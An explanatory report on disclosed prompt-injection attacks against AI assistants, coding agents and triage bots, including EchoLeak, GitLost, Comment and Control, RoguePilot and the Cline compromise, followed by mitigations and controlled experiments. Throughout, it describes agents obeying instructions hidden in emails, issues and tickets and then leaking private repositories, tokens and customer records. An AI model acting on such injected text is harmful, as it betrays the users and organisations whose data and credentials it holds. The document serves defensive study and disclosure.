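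Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk assessment method from the car industry and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. An attack that often fails can still receive such a rating, so the 73% is not a success rate. After Google's changes, they lowered the ratings to between very low and medium.

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and sped up work that was already under way. It required users to confirm sensitive operations in more cases, improved the removal of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations to check the defences, but its statement includes no figures for the results. It also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks on a live product. Google may have meant that no criminal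 was known to have used them.

Asking the user to confirm an action helps only if the request comes first. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the security company Salt Labs got Manus, an AI agent connected to Gmail, to run code hidden in an email, and that Manus warned its owner only afterwards. The flaw has since been fixed.

Google's response to the invitations was much more active than its response to HiddenLayer five months earlier. The company may have changed its view of prompt injection, or it may have considered an attack that opens a window more serious than one that produces a false sentence. The two problems also allow different fixes. Software can detect that the assistant has requested to operate a boiler and ask for confirmation first, but it has no equally clear signal that a sentence in a summary came from an attacker's instructions.

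### What disclosures can prove

One successful attack proves that a path exists from an outsider's text to a user's data or devices. The proof is stronger when the vendor reproduces the attack on its own systems, as Microsoft did with Permiso's. A researcher can also give the vendor enough material to repeat the test. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a disclosure by Håkon Måløy about Word, says that Microsoft received steps, videos, the assumptions behind the test and the exact prompts. Outsiders can seldom repeat such a test, because they cannot go back to the version of a cloud service from before the patch.

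How often an attack works is much less certain. Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, according to Fortune (2025). They were looking for a combination that would get past several safeguards, so their result is little evidence of an ordinary sender's chance of success on the first try. The long search also does not prove that the finished attack was unreliable. It might have worked nearly every time or only with certain questions. Neither Ravia nor Permiso reports the number of attempts and successes.

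The lack of known victims is limited evidence that EchoLeak was never exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency marked its exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after the disclosure. Employees were unlikely to report an attack, because a successful theft would have looked like an answer with a broken image and no mention of the email. Microsoft runs the service and can look for traces more easily, so its statement that no customers were affected deserves more weight than Aim's, although outsiders cannot repeat that check.

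Counting disclosures is a poor way to compare products. Copilot accounts for several of the best-documented cases, which could mean that it is weaker than its competitors, that more researchers test it, or that Microsoft more readily assigns public identifiers to such flaws. HiddenLayer found real flaws in Gemini, but a search of vulnerability records would probably miss them because Google declined to track them as a security issue.

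Flaws also become public months after they are reported to vendors. Måløy agreed to wait 90 days before publishing, then extended the period twice, to 144 days. Cato sent Microsoft its first report on ReLeak in late July, and the public learned of the flaw in December. A company that searched for known Copilot flaws in October 2026 would have found no account of ReLeak, although Microsoft had not yet finished patching two of the flaw's three routes.

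## Disclosed flaws in bots that triage issues, tickets and code reviews

Most of the email and document attacks worked only after someone asked the assistant a question. Triage bots, which read each new item and sort or answer it, often run without being asked. A stranger's post can trigger the bot, which may act before any employee has read the post.

### How an issue starts an AI workflow

The best-documented cases come from GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. On a public repository, anyone with an account can usually open an issue to report a bug or request a feature, or a pull request to propose a change to the code. The repository's owners can automate responses to such events with a service called GitHub Actions. They write a workflow, a file that names an event and lists the steps to run when it occurs.

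GitHub then starts a temporary machine and runs the steps on it. In an AI workflow, one step puts the issue's title and text into a prompt and passes it to a model, along with tools for tasks such as reading files, running commands or posting comments. The machine also holds a token that GitHub issues for the run, which gives access to the repository, and usually a key for using the model at the owner's expense. Owners can add other credentials, such as a password for publishing new versions of their software.

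These credentials belong to the repository's owners, but the text in the prompt may come from anyone. *GitInject* (2026), which introduces a framework for testing such workflows on live GitHub repositories, describes the agents as a natural target because they combine untrusted text with elevated permissions. An attacker's gain depends on what the model can access and whether the attacker can see its output. This is easy on a public repository, where a triage bot normally replies in public.

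### GitLost and the public reply

In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. This feature lets owners describe a task in a plain text file, which GitHub converts into an Actions workflow run by an AI agent (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026).

According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the vulnerable workflow read an issue's title and text and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma put instructions in an issue on a public repository, and the agent copied the contents of a private repository into a public comment. The workflow had all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta, and it sent data out through the comments it was designed to post.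 The link filters that failed in EchoLeak would have been irrelevant here, because the comment needed neither a link nor an image.

The workflow started only when a maintainer or another piece of automation assigned the issue, so an attacker couldn't trigger it just by opening the issue. This is a weak safeguard, because assigning an issue is routine and doesn't mean anyone has approved its text as instructions.

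According to BeyondMachines, Invariant Labs had already demonstrated the path from a public issue to a private repository in 2025, using assistants such as Claude Desktop. A user had to ask the assistant to look at the issues in that version, while Noma's used an automatic trigger instead.

Accounts of GitLost differ on where the fault lies. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that no code fix is possible and adds that GitHub had not documented the problem. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* puts more blame on the workflow's excessive permissions. It notes that GitHub had already told owners in its security guidance to grant as few permissions as possible and to send sensitive write operations through separate jobs.

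Noma is probably right that no patch can guarantee a model will ignore instructions in an issue. But an owner can prevent this leak, whatever the model does, by denying the workflow access to private repositories. Moving writing into a separate job helps less when the workflow is meant to post comments, because that job would have to detect private material in a comment it would otherwise allow.

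### Credentials within the model's reach

GitLost exposed the contents of a repository. In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed "Comment and Control", a method for extracting credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists three affected products: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The researchers placed instructions in pull-request titles, issue text and comments, which made the agents leak access tokens and model API keys.

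The name is a play on "command and control", the term for the systems attackers use to direct hijacked computers. In this attack, GitHub could carry both the attacker's instructions and the stolen credentials. A stolen key can be more useful than a stolen document because the attacker can keep using it, without going through the model again, until it expires or its owner revokes it.

By default, GitHub limits the attack by withholding an owner's stored credentials from workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork, the separate copy of a repository in which outsiders usually work. This protection doesn't cover workflows triggered by a new issue, so a hostile sentence can be dangerous in an issue even if it would be harmless in a pull request from a fork.

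Anthropic raised its rating of the flaw in its tool from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid a $100 reward. According to Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted, the company said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic still blocked a command the attack had used and added security advice to its documentation. GitHub called the problem in its agent an architectural limitation. All three vendors paid rewards, but none published a security advisory or requested an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, according to Claw Times, citing The Register.

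A severity score reflects how much damage an attack could do, while a vendor may set the reward partly by whether it had ever promised to prevent that attack. This could explain why a flaw with a near-maximum score earned only $100. Blocking one command makes the demonstrated attack harder but leaves the credentials on a machine that the model can operate.

The lack of advisories probably matters more here than it would have for EchoLeak. Microsoft could fix Copilot on its own servers for every customer. With GitHub Actions, each customer's own workflow file determines who can start the agent and what it can reach. A company that never hears about the attack has little reason to change that file.

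In February 2026, Orca Security disclosed RoguePilot, a flaw involving Codespaces, GitHub's online environment for editing and running code. Developers can open a Codespaces workspace directly from an issue. When a developer did this, GitHub immediately gave the issue's description to Copilot as a prompt, even though the developer had not asked Copilot anything.

This is worse than the usual mixing of a request with fetched content. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the stranger's text replaced I, the user's request, instead of arriving in C, the fetched content. Training a model to follow the user and ignore commands in fetched content wouldn't address this, because the application presented the stranger's text as the user's request.

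Orca's researcher, Roi Nisimi, used the flaw to obtain a token that could read and change the repository. Copilot was supposed to access only files within the project's folder, but the restriction had a gap. Nisimi then sent the token out through an editor feature that automatically downloads supporting files from web addresses. He and a colleague had previously reported that attackers could use this feature to leak data from another coding tool, Cursor. Cursor's developer responded by turning the feature off by default, but it was still on in Codespaces. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, patched RoguePilot after Orca's report, according to The Hacker News (2026).

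### The Cline compromise

In February 2026, an unknown intruder exploited a similar weakness in Cline, an open-source AI coding tool that had recently reached five million installations. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers had added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude analysed every new issue and replied. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow, and Claude could run commands on the machine running it.

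Cline had restricted the workflow's GitHub token to reading the code and writing to issues. The danger came from the cache, where GitHub keeps files between runs to save time. The triage workflow shared its cache with another workflow that published a test version of Cline each night. An attacker who gained control of the triage machine could plant files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would later run them on a machine that held Cline's publishing credentials.

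Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and tested it on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected instructions in every attempt. *Clinejection* (2026) explains that anyone holding the nightly credentials could also publish the ordinary version of Cline. Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, then followed up by email and with a direct message to Cline's chief executive, but got no substantive response. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of his public disclosure on 9 February.

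When Cline then replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry from which programmers install software packages, and left the exposed one active. The next day, someone wrote anonymously to Khan claiming to have working credentials. He forwarded the message to Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

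The new version installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on its owner's computer, without asking. It remained the current version for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. This was about normal traffic for the package. The security company Socket, in a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, put Cline's npm downloads at around 90,000 a week, so an average eight-hour period would have

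90,000 × 8 / 168 ≈ 4,300

downloads. The number of affected people is unknown, since automated systems also download packages and one person can do so several times. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

Security companies disagreed about how dangerous the unauthorised update was to those who installed it. Likhith, whose company StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, warned that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service with broad access to the machine. In The Hacker News (2026), Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because the update did not install or start that service. Plate's assessment fits the published evidence better, because Cline compared the files and found that the update changed only the version number and added a command to install the OpenClaw package.

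The limited damage is a poor measure of how serious the access was, because the intruder could have put malware in the same update. If the anonymous message to Khan was truthful, its sender also had credentials for one of the registries that distribute Cline's editor extension, though Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions of the extension.

It is less certain how the intruder obtained the npm token. Rizwan confirms that the triage bot had the flaw and that someone used the exposed token, but does not say that the thief got it through the bot. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly workflow from 31 January to 3 February and called the bot "the most obvious path". *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes with "HIGH confidence" that someone found Khan's public test repository and used instructions in issue titles to steal the credentials on 27 January. The intruder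 therefore most likely obtained the token through prompt injection. If that reconstruction is correct, the theft happened nearly four weeks after Khan's private report, and Cline could have prevented it by answering him.

Each normal Cline release carried a signed record linking it to the source code and workflow that produced it. The unauthorised version had no such record, and StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it 14 minutes after publication. But npm still accepted the old token, so the missing record could alert anyone who checked for it but did not prevent installation. Cline has since moved all its npm publishing to the signed process and removed its AI triage workflows.

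### Support tickets and web forms

Companies also invite text from strangers through sales forms and service desks. Salesforce's customer-records software has a feature, Web-to-Lead, that turns an enquiry on a company's website into a record of a potential customer. Noma found that instructions in a Web-to-Lead form's description field could make Salesforce's Agentforce agents leak other customer data. Noma reported the flaw, called ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025 and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025).

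ForcedLeak began only when an employee asked Agentforce about the lead submitted through the form, according to Information Security Buzz. Such a question is reasonable to expect, since sales teams collect leads to follow them up. The attack also relied on a gap in Salesforce's list of approved web addresses, involving a domain whose registration had expired.

By 8 September, Salesforce had secured the expired domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses for agent output, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. These fixes stop data from leaving by that route, but a hostile enquiry could still make an agent give a false summary of the lead.

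An attack inside a company may not need an outside address. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, tested the Now Assist agents in ServiceNow's ticketing system. He created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, then put instructions in one ticket's description. When an administrator used an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent enlisted a more powerful agent that could read and change records. The contents of a restricted ticket ended up in the low-privileged user's ticket, where that user could read them.

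ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The attack worked because agents run by default with the permissions of the person who starts them, in this case an administrator. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email out the contents of records. He notes that the attacks depend on agents using their tools without supervision, so requiring a person to approve each sensitive action would interrupt the attacks.

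Outsiders can also inject prompts through Atlassian's service desk. In a demonstration by Cato Networks (2025), an outsider submitted a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee later ran an AI action on it. The action ran with the employee's permissions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to data and tools. It could then write internal data to the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

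A support ticket can reach software unrelated to customer service. Snyk (2025) discusses research by Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs, who showed that a malicious support ticket in Atlassian's Jira could hijack a developer's AI agent, Cursor, if the developer had connected it to Jira. The customer who writes such a ticket may not know that a developer's agent will read it or which files that agent can open.

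### Flaws and customer settings

Vendors mostly accepted responsibility for behaviour that customers could not easily have anticipated or controlled. Microsoft patched RoguePilot, a flaw in which GitHub itself turned an issue into a prompt, and Salesforce restricted where its agents could send output. Vendors were more likely to treat the result as a configuration problem when customers could have chosen safer settings.

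ServiceNow patched one flaw in Now Assist and a related programming interface, CyberScoop reports. But according to Costello, its security team told him that the behaviour behind the ticket attack, in the same product family, was intended, and the company responded by clarifying its documentation. Atlassian likewise warns customers that letting agents act for people through MCP carries inherent risks, including prompt injection.

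The vendors can reasonably argue that they can't know which of a customer's repositories are confidential, or whether a bot needs to run commands. Cline had deliberately opened its bot to every GitHub user and given it broad tools. Rizwan accepts that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which would let them run commands on the machine. Anthropic could hardly have prevented that choice without removing features that other customers use safely.

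The argument is weaker when the risky setting is the default. ServiceNow automatically places agents deployed to the same channel in one team and allows them to find each other, which Costello says many administrators don't realise. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the attack is "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". A customer who never chose these settings has not misconfigured anything in the ordinary sense. ServiceNow could turn the feature off by default, although its agents would then be less capable when first installed.

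Even customers who follow the usual advice can miss how one setting affects another. Cline had limited its triage token as security guidance recommends, but the shared cache let an attacker get around that limit. Khan describes the cache's behaviour as "often misunderstood", and says a GitHub change in November 2025 made attacks through it much easier. Cline added its bot a month later. Only GitHub could have changed how the cache worked, so Cline was not solely to blame.

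The label also affects who learns of a flaw because a change to the documentation, unlike a public record, reaches only customers who reread it. Administrators who set up their agents before ServiceNow's clarification could easily still be running the same defaults. When the ticketing system, agent and model come from three different companies, administrators may not know whose documentation to check.

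## Deployment choices that raise the risk

A company that installs an AI feature usually cannot retrain the model, but it can often decide whose text the feature reads, when it runs, what else it can open and where its output goes. CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, shows how these choices combine. According to Dataconomy (2025), an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request, and Copilot Chat would follow them when a developer asked about that pull request. Copilot worked with the developer's permissions, so it could search private repositories for source code and keys. It then sent the results out through GitHub's own image service.

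The table lists CamoLeak and nine other disclosed attacks. "Requested" means a person had to ask the feature for something, and "secrets" are credentials such as keys and tokens.

| Case | Who can write | Trigger | What the feature can read | Secrets within reach | Output channel | Human check before effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Anyone who can email an employee | Requested | The employee's mail, files and chats | Any in that content | Image address | None |
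| Copilot summaries (Permiso) | Anyone who can email an employee | Requested | Mail and Teams messages | Any in that content | Link in the summary | User must click |
| Calendar invitations (Gemini) | Anyone who can invite the user | Requested | Calendar, mail and connected services | None reported | Devices, apps and web pages | Missing for some actions |
| CamoLeak (Copilot Chat) | Authors of pull requests | Requested | The developer's private repositories | Keys in the code | Image address | None |
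| GitLost (GitHub Agentic Workflows) | Any GitHub user | Assignment of the issue | Public and private repositories | None reported | Public comment | None before posting |
| Comment and Control (three coding agents) | Authors of issues, pull requests and comments | Automatic in two of three | The repository and the run's machine | Access tokens and model keys | Comments, review findings and logs | None before output |
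| Cline's triage bot | Any GitHub user | Automatic | The code and the run's machine | Publishing credentials, through a shared cache | Commands on the machine | None |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce) | Anyone who fills in the web form | Requested | Customer records | None reported | Trusted web address | None reported |
| Now Assist (ServiceNow) | Users who can open tickets | Requested | Whatever the administrator can read | None reported | The attacker's own ticket | None |
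| Service desk (Atlassian) | Anyone who can submit a ticket | Requested | Whatever the employee can read | None reported | The ticket | None reported |

In all ten cases, the feature could access something that the attacker could not. Seven attacks ran only when a user made a request, so switching off automatic triggers would not have prevented them. Only the attack on Copilot summaries needed the victim to do anything after the model answered, which was to click a link.

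The disclosed cases are a selected sample, so a deployment choice that recurs in them is a suspected cause, but how often it recurs does not show how much it raises the risk. If 95% of workplace assistants could read everything their users can, about 95% of disclosed cases would share that trait even if it made no difference. Asking whether an attack would still have worked without the choice is more informative.

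### Open write access with an automatic trigger

An automatic trigger lets the attacker decide when and how often the feature runs. SecurityWeek reports that in Comment and Control, the Anthropic and Google tools ran without any action by the victim, while GitHub's Copilot Agent ran only after someone assigned the hostile issue to it. GitHub's *Example*, a guide for maintainers of open-source projects, points out that even failed attempts use up the owner's computing time and model tokens.

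The easiest change is to run the feature only on text from authors the company already trusts. GitHub Agentic Workflows does this with integrity filtering, which grades each issue, comment and pull request mainly by the author's relationship to the repository and removes items below a chosen level before they reach the model. On public repositories, the default level admits owners, members, collaborators and some trusted bots. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that GitHub checks the author as well as the wording because attackers learn to rephrase their text and stricter wording filters block more harmless posts.

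With the default setting, a triage bot would ignore reports from strangers, which it is meant to sort. GitHub suggests a lower level for triage, which admits contributors but excludes people with no association with the project. Many people who report a bug have never contributed code, so the bot would still miss their reports. A maintainer can admit a single issue by adding an approval label, but must read the issue first, which is part of the work the bot was meant to do.

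GitHub does not apply the filter to private repositories by default. Everything there counts as approved, including a customer's email that an employee has pasted into an issue. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that GitHub's protections failed against GitLost after Noma tried several variations. The article does not mention this filter, so it is unclear whether the tested workflow used it.

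Agentic Workflows has a simpler barrier for pull requests. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, workflows triggered by a pull request do not run on pull requests from forks unless the owner allows it. Under that default, outside contributors get no automatic AI review.

### Read access wider than the task

An owner can prevent a leak like GitLost by listing the repositories the workflow may read. Without a list, GitHub's documented default lets the workflow read every repository its token can open. A narrow list also keeps the agent from reading some useful background, such as a private repository where a colleague has already diagnosed the same bug.

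Filtering by author does not replace this limit. GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos", because Agentic Workflows tracks where private data came from but does not yet stop it from leaving.

Credentials are easier to withhold from a model than documents because the model can usually do its work without seeing a credential. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "don't trust agents with secrets" among the design principles of Agentic Workflows. An ordinary program can hold a key and make the permitted calls for the model. This takes more engineering, and the model can't use the key in ways the programmer did not foresee, even when they would be useful.

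Guan told SecurityWeek that after Comment and Control, Google added warnings to its model's instructions but left the model's tools unchanged. Like Anthropic's block on a single command, this approach lets the agent do more than a narrow set of tools would, but the agent can still do much of what an attacker would want.

Narrowing what Microsoft 365 Copilot can read is harder, since wide access to a company's information is much of what customers pay for. According to Microsoft, every prompt runs with the permissions of the person who enters it. Administrators can keep Copilot from processing files and emails with chosen sensitivity labels, but according to the April 2026 documentation, this protection doesn't cover calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025. While a protected file is open in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, Copilot's skills in that program stop working, so an employee who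 works on confidential documents all day would lose much of Copilot's help.

### Text of mixed trust in one context

EchoLeak worked because a single search retrieved a stranger's email along with private files. The simplest remedy is to keep such email away from the model. Microsoft (2026) has announced a control that does this for Copilot. When an administrator turns it on, Copilot cannot refer to, summarise or draw on mail from outside the organisation, although employees can still read it. According to a Microsoft (2026) roadmap entry, the control also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish to Copilot. It is off by default and still in preview, and in November 2026 Microsoft postponed the start of its general release from January 2027 to June 2027.

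Blocking Copilot from processing external email would be a major drawback for anyone whose work arrives from outside. A sales manager, for example, could no longer ask it to summarise a client's messages. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) notes that the block also applies to mail already in the inbox, so the same question can get a different answer once the block is on. The control also treats mail between a corporate group's separate Microsoft 365 environments as external, even when the group has formally linked them.

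Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the block only to likely targets, such as executives, through administrative units, which group accounts so they can be managed together. According to Microsoft's April documentation, Copilot policies do not support these units, so administrators should check that the restriction works before relying on it.

The control identifies external mail by the sender's domain. If an employee forwards a stranger's email to a colleague, the forwarded copy presumably counts as internal. Copilot could also still read a stranger's text saved in a company file, because the control applies only to email.

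### Participant-aware access control

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose participant-aware access control as a way to let an assistant read an outsider's email without giving that outsider private data. An ordinary assistant checks whether the person asking may read a document. Under the proposed control, the assistant checks the permissions of every active participant, defined as "any user involved in the interaction with the system".

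If P is the set of active participants and A(d) is the set of people who may read document d, the assistant may use d only if

P ⊆ A(d)

Everyone in P must therefore also be in A(d). If someone is not, the assistant leaves the document out or, where the user reviews each draft, asks for explicit consent to include it.

Suppose Alice and Charlie work for a company and Bob is a supplier. All three may read the delivery schedule, but only Alice and Charlie may read the budget. When Alice asks for a draft reply to Charlie, the assistant can use both documents. When she replies to Bob and copies Charlie, P is {Alice, Bob, Charlie}, so the assistant can use only the schedule. An instruction in Bob's email to reveal the budget would fail even if the model followed it, because the budget is not in the context.

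This protection does not depend on recognising an attack. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a manager and an attacker may ask for the same fact in the same words, so the system has to check who is asking. However, a reply to Bob can't use the budget, even for a harmless purpose, unless Alice consents.

How well the rule protects against outside writers depends on whether the author of a retrieved email counts as a participant. In EchoLeak, the employee was not replying to the attacker, whose email only came up in a search. In Bhatt and colleagues' examples, the participants are the people who will receive or read the output: the recipient of a reply, anyone copied in, and the readers of a shared document. No one in those examples is a participant merely because a search retrieved their email.

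If P leaves out the author, it contains only the employee. Every file the employee can open then passes the test, and EchoLeak still works because the image address sends the data to someone whose access the system never checked. The rule therefore guarantees confidentiality only if the output cannot reach anyone outside P.

Limiting the assistant to files that every author of the text it reads may open would have prevented the EchoLeak theft, because the attacker had no right to read the company's files. But one newsletter among the search results would then keep every private file out of the answer. The assistant could drop the newsletter instead, in effect applying Microsoft's block on external mail to one question at a time. That seems a better compromise than a permanent block, because the employee could still ask about a client's email on its own. Comparing the email with a private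 budget would require consent, and people who see such requests all day may start to approve them without reading.

Microsoft has deployed a related rule in Copilot Tuning, its service for training models on a company's own documents. A person may use such a model only if they have permission to read every document it was trained on. Bhatt and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, do not report that the rule has been deployed for retrieval. Neither version would protect a classifier from an email written to manipulate it into assigning a high priority rating, because that attack needs no private data.

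### Rendered links and public replies

GitHub closed the channel CamoLeak used to send data out by turning off images in Copilot Chat, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*. Losing images is a small loss for users because the chat is mostly about code. Allowing images only from trusted addresses would keep more functionality, but EchoLeak and CamoLeak both sent data out through trusted services.

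A triage bot that answers the public can't easily give up its output channel. GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps the channel but limits the kinds of output. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, the agent has read-only permissions and must request any change to GitHub through a declared type of output, such as creating an issue. GitHub blocks anything the owner has not declared, so a bot that may only comment cannot open a pull request. BeyondMachines reports that in an earlier attack on assistants connected to GitHub, a new pull request carried private data into a public repository.

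This limit alone could not have stopped GitLost, because the owner had allowed the bot to comment. GitHub's design also removes secrets from output, but Noma's test extracted the contents of README files, which describe a project in ordinary prose. Software can recognise the format of many keys much more easily than it can tell a private description from a public one. An owner who can't remove the bot's access to private repositories could restrict the bot to a few prepared replies, but users would then get fewer useful answers.

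A person could also approve each reply, but this takes time, and the reviewer can stop only what they notice. Bhatt and colleagues describe an email whose hidden instructions make an assistant look up a project's revenue, $7 million, and propose a meeting on 7 May. The user sees a normal draft and sends it, and the attacker reads the revenue from the date. Approval is more useful when the proposed action is clearly unrelated to the request, such as opening a window after a question about the calendar.

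### Labels that other automation obeys

When a program acts on a model's label without review, an injection that makes the model choose "refund" or "urgent" can trigger the same action as a legitimate label, because the program has no record of why the model chose it. None of the ten cases depended on this, so the argument for avoiding it rests only on how such an attack would work.

GitHub's approval labels raise an outsider's issue to the approved level so that other agents may read it. GitHub intends people to apply these labels after reviewing the issue, but an owner might also let a triage bot apply one, such as "triaged", which is among GitHub Next's examples. Text in a hostile issue could then cause the bot's model to approve the issue for a second model with more permissions. The documented rules require a check on who gave an emoji reaction before it counts as approval, but they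 require only that a label be present.

The easiest change is to let only people apply labels that trigger actions, and to have the model record its suggestions under a different label. A company can limit the extra work by reviewing only suggestions with serious consequences. If a service desk receives 10,000 tickets and the model recommends refunds for 2% of them, staff would check 200 refunds, though customers entitled to a refund would wait longer.

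GitHub gives similar advice for spam detection, where the bot has to read posts from everyone. It tells owners not to apply the bot's output without review. This reduces the harm from a hostile post, but a person has to check each item before the bot's verdict takes effect.

### Memory and saved summaries

An assistant may save facts or summaries for use in later conversations. If it saves an injected instruction, the instruction can affect those conversations even after someone deletes the original comment. The saved text may also look more trustworthy than its source, because the application attributes it to the assistant instead of to the stranger who wrote the comment.

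GitHub's author-based filter could fail in the same way. GitHub Next says that the built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot, and that content from trusted bots counts as approved. If Copilot summarised a stranger's issue and posted the summary as a comment, the comment would count as approved even if it repeated the stranger's instruction. A maintainer could hide the comment from other agents with a disapproving reaction, but only after noticing the problem.

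No case in the table depended on a model's saved memory. The closest case is Cline, where a cache carried files from the triage bot's run into a later run that had publishing credentials. GitHub's specification for safe outputs includes a chapter on the integrity of cache memory, so its engineers have at least considered the risk.

The simplest way for a company to avoid this problem is to start each run without saved text from earlier ones. The assistant then has to reread a long thread every time, and users have to repeat their preferences. A less restrictive option is to save only what the user typed, which keeps preferences but loses any information the assistant got from documents. If the assistant has to save summaries, the application can link each one to the original text and trust it no more than its least trusted source.

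### Scanning code for prompt injection

GitHub also offers tools that look for these weaknesses while programmers are still writing an AI application. In July 2026, *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced a check for "system prompt injection" in JavaScript and TypeScript code. Judging by its name, it probably looks for outside text that ends up in the developer's standing instructions. A newer feature, in preview as of October 2026, scans AI applications and agents for risks including indirect prompt injection. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, customers have to turn on this feature separately from GitHub's general AI scan.

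Scanning doesn't remove any function from the finished application, but developers have to investigate the warnings. GitHub cautions that its general AI scan can produce false positives, and the scan for AI applications probably can too. Some warnings will also be correct without pointing to a mistake. For example, a triage bot is supposed to pass strangers' text to a model, so the developer can't remove that flow without removing the bot, and has to limit what the bot can read and do instead.

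## Controlled experiments on summarisers, classifiers and routers

Experiments can measure how often an attack works, which disclosures rarely report. Published success rates range from near zero to 100%, partly because researchers tested different models and counted success differently.

### One hidden passage in an email

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a small test that the security company Forcepoint ran on a summariser. An Outlook add-in sent each email's headers and body to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a one-sentence instruction to summarise. Gibney prepared two emails that looked almost identical on screen, but one also contained 472 characters that Outlook did not display. These made up nearly half of what the model received.

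Gibney chose four outcomes to measure before the test and ran the summariser ten times on each email. All ten summaries of the injected email gave a false invoice amount, more than five times the real one, and a false date. None included the real deadline or the person named in the visible text. All ten summaries of the clean email got these details right.

The email fooled Gibney's summariser in all ten runs, but Gibney had set the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to zero. The runs were therefore close to ten copies of a single trial. They show that this email reliably fooled this summariser, but not how often a different email would. Had the runs been independent, the chance of ten successes would have been below 5% for any true success rate under 74%. Gibney also left out every recommended safeguard on purpose, and calls the design the most vulnerable way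 to build such a system.

### Whether the assistant fetches the text

Forcepoint's summariser received the hostile email directly. An assistant that answers questions from a whole mailbox has to find the email first. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most earlier tests assumed the assistant would find it. In some tests, the user asked about the latest email, and the researchers made sure that this was the hostile one.

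Many assistants search with an embedding model, which turns the question and each document into vectors. The search returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's. If it returns five, a planted document D is among them only when

sim(E(q), E(D)) > s₅

Here q is the question, E is the embedding model, sim measures the similarity of two vectors, and s₅ is the score of the fifth-best legitimate document. A passage of instructions to a model has little in common with a question about travel expenses, so its similarity score is low.

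Chang and colleagues used 100 questions from each of 11 public search collections and planted one hostile text per question. Ordinary injected text never reached the top five results. When a program added about ten tokens chosen to raise the similarity score, the text reached the top five nearly every time in most collections. Finding these tokens cost as little as $0.21 per question.

The attacker has to guess the question, and the attack works better if the attacker knows which embedding model the assistant uses. Text tuned on one small model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the assistant used an OpenAI model. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that also match keywords or re-rank the results, and they acknowledge that these steps might weaken the attack.

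The zero result overstates the protection a mailbox gives. In tests on one employee's mail from the public Enron archive, an email that repeated the expected question ranked in the top five every time in four of five attack tasks. A feature that reads everything it receives, such as a classifier that rates each incoming email, has no such barrier and will read the hostile email too.

### A contest against an email assistant

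*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest, organised largely by Microsoft researchers, to attack a simulated email assistant. A simulated user asked the assistant for a summary of recent mail or asked it a question about a project. Contestants wrote one of the emails the assistant might read and tried to make the assistant send a message to a specified address. In the hardest task, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email.

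Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 prompt injection attempts in two phases. They knew how the defences worked and learned which stages each attempt passed, but could not see the model's output.

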